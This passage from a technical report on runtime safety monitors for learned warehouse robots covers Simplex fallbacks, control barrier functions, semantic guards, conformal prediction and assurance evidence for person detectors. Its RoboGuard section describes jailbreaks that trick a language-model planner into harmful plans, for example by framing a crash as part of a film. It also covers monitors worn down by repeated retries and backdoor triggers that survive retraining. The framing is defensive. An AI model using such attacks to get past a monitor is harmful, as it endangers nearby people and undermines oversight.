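*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proposes a more ambitious method, which predicts the smallest distance between the robot and a person while the robot is stopping, instead of assuming that the person approaches at a constant speed. It treats the person's acceleration as constant during the short braking phase and relies on the safety allowance to cover the error. This gains time when someone is walking away or slowing down. But people can turn round abruptly, so whoever sets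 the allowance has to know how quickly they do it.

These replies about speed and layout show that the 2.03 m can be adjusted to some degree. They don't change the 1.8 m, because a robot can fall even when it is standing still, however well it predicts where people will go. The worst case in the standards is also less extreme than critics suggest, because it assumes a person who is walking. A worker jogging at 3 m/s would raise the 2.03 m to 3.15 m.

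Bivans proposes a graded response, in which the robot slows down, takes another route or pauses before making a hard stop. This is compatible with a strict protective stop, provided that the two remain separate. The learned software needs no certification to detect someone 8 m away and choose another aisle, because the scanner and safety controller still stop the robot at the calculated distance, whatever the software's output. If the software fails to detect the person, the robot loses a few seconds to an avoidable protective stop. The arrangement fails only if the maker later shortens the protective distance because the software has performed well.

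## Constraining the learned policy while the robot works

The protective stop reacts only to distance, so it does nothing when the robot holds out a box cutter blade first. A policy that keeps making the robot walk too fast towards people will also trigger the stop repeatedly. A maker can therefore put a runtime monitor between the policy and the motors to check each action before the robot carries it out. Engineers can prove that the monitor works under stated assumptions if it checks only positions and speeds, but they have to rely on test results if it has to judge what an action means.

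### Letting the policy act while a fallback still works

The classic arrangement is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one drives the machine. In the warehouse robot, the learned policy is the high-performance controller, and the safe controller is a fallback that brakes to a balanced standstill. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority without having to verify that controller.

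Fighter aircraft already use the idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An onboard system predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot. Similarly, a robot's monitor doesn't have to interpret the policy's millions of weights.

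For the warehouse robot, one cycle could go like this:

1. The policy proposes the next 0.2 s of movement.
2. The monitor predicts where that movement would take the robot.
3. From there, it predicts the whole fallback, until the robot stands still.
4. If the robot keeps its distance from people throughout and ends in a posture it can hold, the policy acts. Otherwise the robot starts the fallback immediately.
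5. The cycle repeats with new sensor data.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, write the condition in step 4 more exactly. With slightly simplified notation, the policy may act if

`x(t) ∈ C for all t from 0 to Δt + T_B, and x(Δt + T_B) ∈ S₀`

Here x(t) is the predicted state of the robot if the policy acts for a time Δt and the fallback then runs for a time T_B. C is the set of allowed states, and S₀ is a set of states, such as standing still, in which the fallback can keep the robot indefinitely.

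Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 m from a stationary person and walks towards that person at 1.5 m/s. It covers 0.30 m in one cycle and needs another 0.45 m to brake, so the policy may act only if the person is at least 1.75 m away. At 1.80 m, the policy may act. One cycle later the robot is 1.50 m away, which is too close for the policy to act again, so the robot brakes and stops 1.05 m from the person.

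A simpler monitor might check only whether the next position is allowed. At 1.50 m, the next position is 1.20 m, which is allowed. At 1.20 m, the next would be 0.90 m, which is too close, so the monitor switches to the fallback. By then it is too late, because the robot needs 0.45 m to brake and stops at 0.75 m, a quarter of a metre too close. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, also give the inertia of physical machines as the reason for looking beyond the next state.

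*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine safe from there. A common switching rule shrinks the recoverable region by the maximum distance the machine can move in one time step, here the 0.30 m.

A monitor that computes too slowly also switches to the fallback too late. Mehmood and colleagues' design addresses this by always storing the last fallback plan that passed the monitor's check. If the next check fails or does not finish in time, the machine runs the stored plan. They prove that the machine stays safe whatever the main controller proposes, provided that the machine starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only plans that remain safe indefinitely. This holds even if the software that writes the fallback plans is faulty, because the monitor checks its output.

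However, the proof needs an accurate model of the machine, and a biped is hard to model accurately. A model that treats the robot as a point braking at 2.5 m/s² is good enough to predict where it stops, but not whether it falls over while stopping. That still depends on the balance controller, whose failure rate nobody knows.

The load also affects how quickly a robot can stop safely. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 s and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. A monitor set for the 0.73 s stop would switch too late for the 0.87 s one.

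One response is to prepare several fallbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a Simplex system can let the main controller operate only within the region from which the fallback is known to recover. Their mobile robot calculates this region for the current context and switches between fallbacks to enlarge it. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation drove it.

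The method also tends to be too cautious. Suppose the policy is about to steer round someone, while the fallback can only brake in a straight line. The monitor stops the robot because braking would bring it too close, even though the policy would have passed at a safe distance. Kim, Menon and colleagues attribute this to judging safety by the fallback's path instead of the policy's. One method they review, gatekeeper, reduces the problem by testing several later times to switch to the fallback and choosing the latest one that works. In the example, it might find that the robot can brake safely after the turn.

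The designer also has to decide when to return control to the policy. If the policy regains control as soon as the condition holds again, the robot may repeatedly stop and start at the 1.75 m boundary, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. Their alternative is to keep the fallback running until a separate release condition holds, for example that the person has been more than 2.5 m away for two seconds.

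### A speed limit that depends on distance

A safety filter avoids the abrupt switch by changing the policy's command as little as possible. Control barrier functions, the most widely used kind, start from a safety margin. Let d be the distance to a person, d_min the smallest permitted distance, and h = d − d_min the margin that is left. The filter enforces this condition:

`rate of change of h ≥ −α · h`

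The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to its current size. The constant α, measured per second, sets how quickly. If the robot walks straight towards a stationary person at speed v, the margin changes at a rate of −v. Putting this into the condition gives −v ≥ −α(d − d_min), or

`v ≤ α · (d − d_min)`

With α = 1 per second and a minimum distance of 1 m, the robot may walk at up to 1.5 m/s from 2.5 m away, up to 0.5 m/s from 1.5 m away, and not at all at 1 m. If it always walks at the limit, its margin beyond the minimum distance shrinks from 1.5 m to 0.55 m after one second and 0.20 m after two, but never reaches zero.

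If the policy outputs a speed of 1.2 m/s at 1.5 m from the person, the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s. If the policy outputs 0.3 m/s, the filter changes nothing. The filter limits only movement towards the person, so the robot can still walk sideways at full speed. The robot moves more smoothly than under the Simplex rule, but it starts to slow down at 2.5 m, whereas the Simplex rule let it walk at full speed until 1.75 m.

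With a larger α, the robot would start slowing later. With α = 2, it could keep its full speed until 1.75 m, but it would then have to brake at 3 m/s², and the example assumes that it can brake at only 2.5 m/s². The largest usable α is therefore about 1.7. The simple formula leaves out this braking limit because it assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A biped changes speed by placing its feet, so the real limit on α is probably lower.

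The guarantee also changes if the person moves. When someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, that speed uses up part of the allowance:

| Distance | Robot's limit, person standing still | Robot's limit, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 m | 1.5 m/s (top speed) | 1.5 m/s |
| 2.6 m | 1.5 m/s (top speed) | 0 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 1.5 m/s | back away at 0.1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | back away at 1.1 m/s |
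| 1.0 m | 0 m/s | back away at 1.6 m/s |

A robot in an aisle can't be expected to walk backwards at 1.6 m/s, possibly into somebody else. The realistic guarantee for a moving person is therefore only that the robot will have stopped approaching by the time the person is close. The filter also doesn't protect people from a fall, since a robot that falls from a standstill can hit someone 1.8 m away.

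Finally, the robot has to measure the distance accurately. If its sensors overestimate d by 0.2 m, it will come as close as 0.8 m while the filter calculates that the margin is intact. If the detector misses a kneeling worker, the filter has no value for d and applies no limit. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs recent position estimates with justified error bounds, a corrective action that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. The robot still needs its safety-rated stop, which should work independently of the filter and have its own sensor.

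### Monitors that judge what an action means

Distance filters treat a wet-floor sign as a small obstacle to go around, whereas staff understand that the floor around it is wet. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that tries to turn this kind of understanding into a barrier the filter can enforce.

In CORE, a vision-language model takes the camera image and outputs short rules in a fixed format, such as "around the wet-floor sign" for an unsafe area or "on the floor" for a safe one. Two further terms, "near" and "between", cover cases such as a row of traffic cones that closes off an area. A second model finds the named objects in the image, and depth data place them on a map with 20 cm cells. CORE uses the distance to the edge of the safe area as h, and a barrier condition with α = 0.25 limits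 the robot's speed towards that edge.

The group tested CORE 60 times in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half the trials, the goal was somewhere the robot should not go, such as behind the cones.

| Safety system | Unsafe trips prevented | Safe trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| CORE with the correct rules supplied | 96.6% | 100% |
| Rules written in advance by a language model | 16.6% | 93.3% |
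| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The third row is the most informative because it used the same filter. General rules such as "avoid hazard signs" failed mainly because nobody knew in advance which objects would matter. On a real four-legged robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 unsafe trips and allowed 13 of 15 safe ones. The filter never failed in either set of tests; the failures came from wrong rules or from rules applied to the wrong place.

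The model's slowness is a serious limitation. It took 4.1 s on average to produce its rules, and the warehouse robot would walk about 6 m in that time. CORE's guarantee depends on the robot recognising an unsafe area before entering it. From the model's measured error rate and delay, and a safe radius of 4 m at the start, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues calculated that at least 90% of trips would stay out of unsafe areas. A robot that makes 800 trips a day could still enter one on up to 80 of them. This is far less reliable than a protective stop, but much better than no contextual protection.

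*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same group, describes RoboGuard, which checks plans instead of movements. RoboGuard starts with three general rules: respect privacy, harm nobody, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model uses the robot's current map to turn these rules into formulas in temporal logic, the notation introduced in the section on requirements. A conventional program then checks the proposed plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them. The robot's planner does not need to be retrained.

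The language model that writes the formulas never receives the user's request, so a prompt that tricks the planner, for example by presenting a crash as part of a film, does not reach the model. The tests covered seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, each in ten wordings and three settings. Without the guard, the planner refused nearly all the plain requests, but automatically generated attacks got it to accept 92.3% of the harmful requests. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. Attackers who could see everything inside the guard succeeded in 5.2% of cases. The robot still completed all the safe tasks.

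RoboGuard's check is only as reliable as its formulas and map. Some failures came from objects with two uses, such as a hammer that could serve as a weapon. The formulas also can't protect a person who is missing from the map. RoboGuard needs a plan with readable steps, so it can't check a vision-language-action model that outputs only movements.

A planner that tries again after each refusal weakens such a monitor. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95ᵏ after k attempts, or 40% after ten and 92% after fifty. Such planners normally retry, so this can happen even if the planner isn't malicious. They propose that the monitor instead approve a whole set of actions at once and control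 the probability that the set contains anything unsafe. The planner can then pick any action in the set without raising that probability. The speed limit above works this way, because it permits every speed up to 0.5 m/s. For plans in words, a maker could at least limit retries and count the attempts in its tests.

In an October 2026 proposal for household robots, which contains no experiments, Tsai and colleagues propose that a protection must be both valid and viable. It is valid if the robot is enforcing the right constraint for the current situation, and viable if the robot still has a way to satisfy that constraint. For example, a robot carrying a full cup may have the right rule, "don't spill on anyone", but detect a person too late to stop gently. CORE's rules address validity and the Simplex condition addresses viability, but a new rule can leave the robot without the fallback it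 was relying on.

They would also give the policy its safety requirements through a separate input, with a record of who may change them. A guest could ask the robot to fetch a book but could not lift the homeowner's ban on entering the study. In the warehouse, a worker could redirect a tote but could not permit handovers. Most current models receive a single instruction along with their camera images, so developers would have to change the model to add this input. It is unclear whether the separation would last through further training.

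### Measuring uncertainty and asking a person

The robot can also ask for help when it is unsure. This requires a measure of uncertainty, but the probabilities a model assigns to its answers are often wrong. For example, a model may assign 90% to answers that are right only 70% of the time.

Conformal prediction uses past cases to correct for this. Suppose a team collects 199 requests whose correct interpretation it knows, and records the probability the model gave to each correct interpretation. The team sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 190th, say 0.15. The robot then lists every interpretation with a probability of at least 0.15. If new requests resemble the collected ones, the list will include the correct interpretation at least 95% of the time, however badly calibrated the model is.

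For example, a worker says "bring the bottle to the bench", and the model gives 62% to the water bottle, 31% to the solvent and 7% to the glue. The water and the solvent are both on the list, so the robot asks which one the worker meant. If the model gives 93% to the water, 5% to the solvent and 2% to the glue, only the water is on the list and the robot goes ahead. A team that wants 99% instead takes the 198th value, perhaps 0.04. The solvent is then on the list in the second case too, so the robot asks.

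*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the technique in a design for a household robot, which rejects a plan or asks for clarification when uncertainty is high. But the promised 95% is an average, so it could consist of 99% for totes and 60% for chemicals. Once kits arrive and requests change, the promise no longer holds until the team collects new cases. It also requires the correct interpretation to be among the options the model considered. Even a robot that understands a request perfectly can miss a hazard, as the robot in the lamp example missed the cord.

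Some doubts remain however good the statistics are. For example, a robot can't tell water from solvent if they come in identical bottles with the labels facing away from its camera. Wan and colleagues prove that if two situations produce the same sensor data but need different decisions, the probabilities of wrongly approving in one and needlessly refusing in the other must add up to at least 100%. A monitor that approves solvent at most 1% of the time must therefore refuse water at least 99% of the time. Turning the bottle to show its label would solve this, whereas using a bigger model would not. The robot should therefore look again before asking a person, particularly since a fleet's questions can easily overwhelm its supervisors.

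### Whether training could replace the monitors

Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that training alone can't make a policy safe enough to run without a monitor. They accept that training improves typical behaviour, and a developer might prefer to rely on it because monitors add delay, extra models and extra ways to fail. But without a monitor, when the policy meets a situation that its training did not cover, nothing checks its commands before they reach the motors. Catastrophic failures are rare in training data, so the policy has learned least about the worst cases. Developers can also test and update a separate monitor without retraining the policy.

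They also use three safety components instead of a single monitor, because a collision filter can't recognise that handing over a knife is dangerous and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision. A monitoring layer assesses risks, a decision gate approves or rejects plans, and an action gate limits motor commands. If a child walks in while the robot is carrying a hot pan, a fixed rule against hot objects near children might freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. In their design, the monitoring layer instead turns the hazard into a limit that the action gate can enforce, such as staying, say, 1.0 m from the child instead of 0.3 m. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance, and the robot takes another route to put the pan down.

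The strongest argument against the gates builds on the problem that Sinha and colleagues raised, that a guardrail for a generalist robot must understand almost everything, down to what a lamp cord can do. If a model with that much understanding existed, it could control the robot directly, and the gates would add only delay and disagreement.

This reply is convincing for semantic hazards but weak for physical ones, since enforcing a speed limit requires no knowledge of lamps. Even for semantic hazards, RoboGuard's results suggest that a separate guard is useful without greater understanding than the planner's. Both ran on GPT-4o, so the improvement from 92.3% to 2.3% must have come from giving the guard different inputs and an explicit set of rules. However, those were attacks, where keeping the attacker's words away from the guard is an obvious advantage. Nobody has shown a similar gain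 for innocent requests with a hidden danger, where the reply is strongest. Two copies of one model may also miss the same hazard, as discussed in the section on layers that fail together.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for AI systems in therapy and schools, where guardrails can enforce a broad set of limits weakly or a narrow set strongly. The warehouse maker can use both kinds, as long as it doesn't assume the broad set is enforced as strongly as the narrow one. A closed task list also gives the semantic monitor much less to check, since a monitor for totes doesn't need to cover lamps.

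Tsai and colleagues argue that robots with more capable policies would still need safe ways to give up on a task, because a robot that can't finish delivering a hot drink must still secure it. That is a good argument for training and testing these behaviours, but Tsai and colleagues leave open whether they belong in the policy or outside it.

### What false alarms cost

If every gate applies its strictest threshold, the caution adds up. Kim, Chen and colleagues warn that the robot may then reject good plans and stop needlessly. If the warehouse robot performs 10,000 safe actions a day and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of them, a supervisor has to handle 100 needless interventions. At two minutes each, these take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day for one robot.

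Supervisors will also learn to dismiss the alarms. If ten further actions a day are really dangerous and the monitor catches all of them, only one in eleven of its 110 daily alarms is justified. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and that this order proved critical to its acceptance. They contrast the system with lift doors, which can reopen for no reason with little harm.

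The effect of false alarms therefore depends on how the robot responds to them. If it only slows down for two seconds each time, 100 false alarms a day slow it for 200 seconds in total. A full stop could make it fall. If one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall, the false alarms alone would make the robot fall once every ten days on average.

Most published tests are too small to show whether a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough. CORE blocked two of 15 safe trips on the real robot, which would be intolerable in a working warehouse. RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks in its real-world test, but a monitor that wrongly blocks 1% of safe tasks would still allow all ten 90% of the time. Safe actions are easy to collect, however. In three days, a maker can run a new monitor alongside the existing protection and log its alarms on about 30,000 actions without letting it intervene.

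## Producing evidence for the learned components

A monitor's false alarms are easy to count because a supervisor has to deal with each one, but a miss is logged only if somebody gets hurt. If the person detector misses a kneeling worker, for example, the speed filter applies no limit and the fallback never starts. A maker that relies on a learned detector therefore has to estimate in advance how often the detector will miss someone.

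### Inside the safety function or around it

The maker first has to decide whether a learned component should perform a safety function. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It assigns each use a level, and the table applies these levels to the warehouse robot.

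| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions inside a safety-related system | A learned detector triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Works inside that system without making such decisions | A network reports that a camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A model writes part of the stop logic |
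| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function makes no automatic decisions | A model helps write a fault display for technicians |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The learned policy walks towards people and so triggers the stop more often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A speech model on an isolated computer reads out order numbers |

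The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but known methods can cover what they miss. For Class III, no such methods are known. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the library code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

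At levels A1 to C, a Class I component can follow the existing standards, and a Class II component needs additional requirements, mainly for verification and validation. For Class III, the report identified no methods in 2024 that would reduce the risk sufficiently. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class. The AI may continue to learn during operation only at level D.

Putting a conventional scanner and a separate computer around the learned policy may not be enough to reach level D. The separation prevents a software crash from disabling the stop, but the policy still determines how often the robot walks up to people, and the report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The policy also seems likely to be Class III, and on a literal reading, there is then no accepted method even for this arrangement. That reading is probably too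 strict, since the report offers its scheme only as an example and the reading would rule out almost every learned robot. But the maker should at least design the stop for the highest rate of approaches the policy could cause.

TR 5469 sets no requirements that a robot can pass or fail. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as covering the same three uses of AI, alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A supplier that cites TS 22440 should therefore name the part and draft it followed.

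The IET, a British engineering institution, points out in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that developers build AI with very different methods from those conventional safety standards recommend. Makers therefore need other arguments to show that it is safe. The IET recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

### How rarely the detector may miss someone

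Suppose people come close to the warehouse robot 10 times an hour, and the maker allows one dangerous miss per million hours, which is the upper limit on dangerous failures for performance level (PL) d. In a million hours, people come close ten million times, so the detector may miss only one approach in ten million. If the policy chooses busier routes and people come close 20 times an hour, the detector may miss only one in twenty million.

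A PL normally measures how often protective equipment fails, not how often a network fails to recognise someone. But the worker is in the same danger either way, so the PL's limit is a reasonable benchmark for the network too. Failures of the electronics also count towards that limit.

To show this rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, the maker would need about 30 million approaches without a miss. At 10 an hour, this would take 3 million hours, or about four years for a fleet of 100 robots that all run the same software.

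Published requirements for learned detectors can be much looser. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. The detector is allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, which is 700,000 times the rate calculated above. This comparison overstates the gap, because the 7% applies to single images and the car also has a driver who can brake. Still, if the warehouse robot used such a detector, other sensors and repeated images would have to reduce missed detections by an enormous factor.

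### Following AMLAS for a person detector

Borg and colleagues built their safety case with AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which ends with a written argument. For the warehouse detector, the stages could look like this:

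| Stage | The maker's task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decide what the detector contributes to stopping in time | Descriptions of the robot, site and detector; the safety requirements assigned to the detector |
| Requirements | Set limits on misses, position errors and changes in conditions | The requirements; results of expert review or simulation |
| Data | Specify, collect and check images | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, a collection log, validation results |
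| Training | Build and compare candidate detectors | The chosen model, a development log, internal test results |
| Verification | Have independent testers look for failures | A test log and results for every requirement |
| Deployment | Install the detector and test the whole system | Integration test results, a log of expected errors |

The scope can greatly reduce what the detector has to do. If a laser scanner at shin height already stops the robot for people standing in the open, the detector mainly has to cover people the scanner cannot detect, such as a worker whose legs are behind a pallet. Hawkins and colleagues accept that conventional equipment can reduce the burden on the learned component, as long as the requirements reflect this.

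The requirements have to cover ordinary performance and robustness to changes such as poor light. One example in AMLAS requires a detector to identify people whatever their pose. Borg and colleagues narrowed this to upright poses, so SMIRK is not designed to detect people sitting or lying on the road. In a warehouse where staff kneel every day, the same restriction would exclude the people most at risk. A better requirement might be to detect anyone within 5 m, in any posture, if at least a quarter of the body is visible.

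AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The figures below are invented.

| Property | Requirement for the warehouse images |
|---|---|
| Relevant | The robot's own cameras record the images at their real height, while it walks and carries totes |
| Complete | People stand, walk, bend, crouch, kneel and lie down, with between a quarter and all of the body visible. Light ranges from 150 lux to glare from an open door. Clothing includes dark overalls, high-visibility vests, hoods and rain ponchos, and some people carry boxes that hide their upper body |
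| Accurate | Each label encloses the whole visible person, and a second person checks every label for someone who is partly hidden |
| Balanced | Kneeling people appear as often as standing people, although staff kneel much less often, and no sex, skin tone or body size dominates |

Six postures, 4 degrees of visibility, 4 kinds of light, 8 kinds of clothing and 5 distances make 3,840 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical data sets will not cover every combination. But a systematic count can show that there are, for example, no images of kneeling people in dark overalls under poor light. The maker must then collect some or justify the gap.

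Careful labelling is worth the effort. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote.

The maker divides the images into development data, internal test data and verification data. The developers never see the verification data, because they might tune the detector to those images alone. Other people collect it, looking for realistic cases that make the detector fail. Borg and colleagues divided eight simulated pedestrians among the sets. The detector learned from three, and the final verification used three others, including a child and a construction worker. The maker of a warehouse robot should likewise keep each worker and each hall in only one set, because otherwise the detector may do well only because it has learned to recognise a particular jacket.

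During training, the developers also choose the confidence at which the detector reports a person. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Borg and colleagues set theirs at 0.448 to keep false detections to 0.1% per image in the development data. That makes sense for a car, because needless emergency braking can kill and the driver cannot counteract it. For the warehouse robot, it is probably better to decide first how many misses to permit and then find out how many needless stops result, since a biped may fall when it stops.

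Verification can include mathematical proofs as well as tests, but proofs are of limited use here. An engineer may be able to prove that the detector's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues note that this reveals little about how the detector performs in rain. It also reveals little about how the detector performs when a worker is wearing a poncho.

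In the deployment stage, the maker tests the detector on the robot's own computer, where it may run more slowly. The maker must also monitor the assumptions behind the earlier tests. For example, if those tests covered only light above 150 lux, the robot could slow down when a light sensor reads below that level, such as after a lamp fails. As with a new monitor, the maker can first log the detector's output without letting it control anything.

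AMLAS lets people inspect the safety argument for a detector, but it doesn't set how many misses are allowed. That limit comes from the risk assessment of the whole robot. SMIRK's safety case includes all 34 items that AMLAS calls for, but it covers only a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### Why more images and sensors help less than expected

The robot records many images during one approach. If its errors were independent, a detector that misses people in 7% of images would miss someone in seven images in a row less than once in a hundred million times. At ten images a second, less than a second of video would seem to meet the target of one in ten million.

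However, the cause of a miss usually lasts longer than one image. A worker kneeling in dark overalls looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so the detector will probably miss the worker again. Borg and colleagues kept all the images from one video in the same part of their development data because they were almost identical. A more realistic estimate separates lasting causes from passing ones:

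`probability of missing a person = q + (1 − q) · pⁿ`

Here q is the share of approaches in which something hides the person from the detector throughout, p is the chance that the detector misses the person in a single image in the other approaches, and n is the number of images. More images reduce only the second term. If q is one in 10,000, the robot will miss at least one approach in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the target. At 73,000 approaches a year, each robot will miss about seven.

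Requirements should therefore apply to sequences as well as to single images. Borg and colleagues require that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses the pedestrian in no more than one image. This penalises clusters of misses, but it sets no limit on misses in the remaining 1% of sequences, which could contain all the prolonged misses.

Tracking means following a person from one image to the next. If a worker walks behind an obstacle such as a pallet, the robot can assume the worker is still there despite a few missing detections. Tracking doesn't help if the worker was already kneeling behind the pallet when the robot entered the aisle, because the robot has no earlier detection to track from.

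A system can also compensate for a detector's errors by taking the majority result from several images, as in an AMLAS example where the detector is right in 80% of images. With five images, the majority would be right 94% of the time if the errors were independent. But collecting three matching images can take 0.3 s at ten images a second. In that time, a worker and a robot walking towards each other get 0.93 m closer, and the maker has to add this to the protective distance.

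Redundancy reduces detection errors only if the second channel does not repeat the first one's mistakes. A second copy of the detector on a separate processor protects against a broken processor, but it makes the same mistakes on the same images. A camera at a different height may see past a pallet that blocks the first camera's view. A laser scanner works in the dark and does not depend on recognising clothing or posture, although a pallet can block it too.

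How the robot combines its sensors also matters. SMIRK uses radar and a camera, but it brakes only if the radar detects an object on a collision course and the camera confirms a pedestrian, so a miss by either one prevents braking. If each missed one person in 1,000, the system would miss about two in 1,000. A robot that stops when either sensor detects someone would miss only one in a million if the errors were independent, but it would also stop needlessly more often.

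That is still ten times the target, and the errors will not be fully independent. If the scanner misses one in 100 of the people the camera has missed, because the same pallets hide them from both, the combined rate rises to one in 100,000. Separate tests of the camera and the scanner do not measure this overlap. The maker has to collect the cases that one sensor missed and test the other on them.

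### When the developer cannot inspect the training data

Borg and colleagues generated all their images and trained their detector from scratch, so they can account for all its training data. The maker of a learned policy can usually account only for its own recordings, such as those of tote-moving, and not for the internet material used to train the model that the policy was built on.

This leaves a large gap in the AMLAS data stage, which requires evidence about all the data used in development. AMLAS allows makers to reuse existing data sets if they explain why the data suit the new purpose, but they cannot do so for data they cannot inspect. Hawkins and colleagues also wrote mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use, especially classifiers.

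If the maker tests the policy on public warehouse videos, the model's original training data may already have included them, and the policy may score well only because it has memorised them. The maker needs to test on new recordings that it has never published or sent to the model's supplier.

A detector also has a correct answer for every image, whereas a policy can carry a tote in many acceptable ways. The policy's movements change what the cameras record next, so a small error can lead to a situation that no stored video contains. The maker therefore has to test the policy while it controls a robot, in simulation or in a real hall, against behavioural requirements like those for the box cutter.

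Further training on well-documented examples doesn't make up for the missing records. A backdoor like the kind Sinha and colleagues describe may survive that training, and ordinary tests probably wouldn't include its trigger phrase. Verification and deployment therefore have to provide more evidence when the data stage provides less.

Makers of detectors face a milder version of this problem, because they too can start from a model that someone else trained. A pretrained model will probably recognise people in unusual clothing better, but the maker can't account for all of its training data. One reasonable approach is to train a second detector only on documented images and compare the two on the verification data. If the pretrained detector misses only slightly fewer people, the second is easier to defend.

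### NVIDIA's cameras outside the robot

Cameras on the ceiling can film a worker who is hidden from the robot by a pallet. NVIDIA has published an open-source design that uses such cameras, called the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint. Its main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. The system works as follows:

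1. Learned software tracks people and the forklift in the camera images and reports events, such as a person entering the loading area.
2. A monitor checks for images unlike the training data, blocked cameras and lost connections.
3. Another component combines the events from several cameras and discards those that are uncertain or out of date.
4. A decision maker switches off the forklift's onboard protection while the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area. The decision maker is a simple program on a separate part of the chip, with its own power supply and clock.
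5. If someone enters the area or the monitor reports a problem, the decision maker switches the onboard protection back on.

This design adds protection when an image is unfamiliar. SMIRK instead rejects objects that don't resemble its training data, to avoid braking unnecessarily, and continues to reject them in later images. A pedestrian in a bulky costume might therefore never trigger the brakes, so SMIRK's approach would be a poor choice for a robot in an aisle.

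NVIDIA's design isolates the decision maker, which protects it from software crashes but not from false information. Suppose the cameras miss a worker kneeling in good light. The images look normal, so the monitor raises no alarm, and the decision maker switches off the protection that might have stopped the forklift. Discarding uncertain events adds to the risk, because even a doubtful sign of a person is a reason for caution. A site could reduce this risk by requiring much less certainty to restore protection than to remove it.

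The warehouse maker could instead use ceiling cameras only to add protection, for example by slowing the robot before it reaches a worker around a corner. If the cameras missed the worker, the onboard stop would still be active. This use would probably fall under level C of TR 5469, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. Using the cameras to switch off the onboard protection looks like level A1, where the detector needs much stronger evidence.

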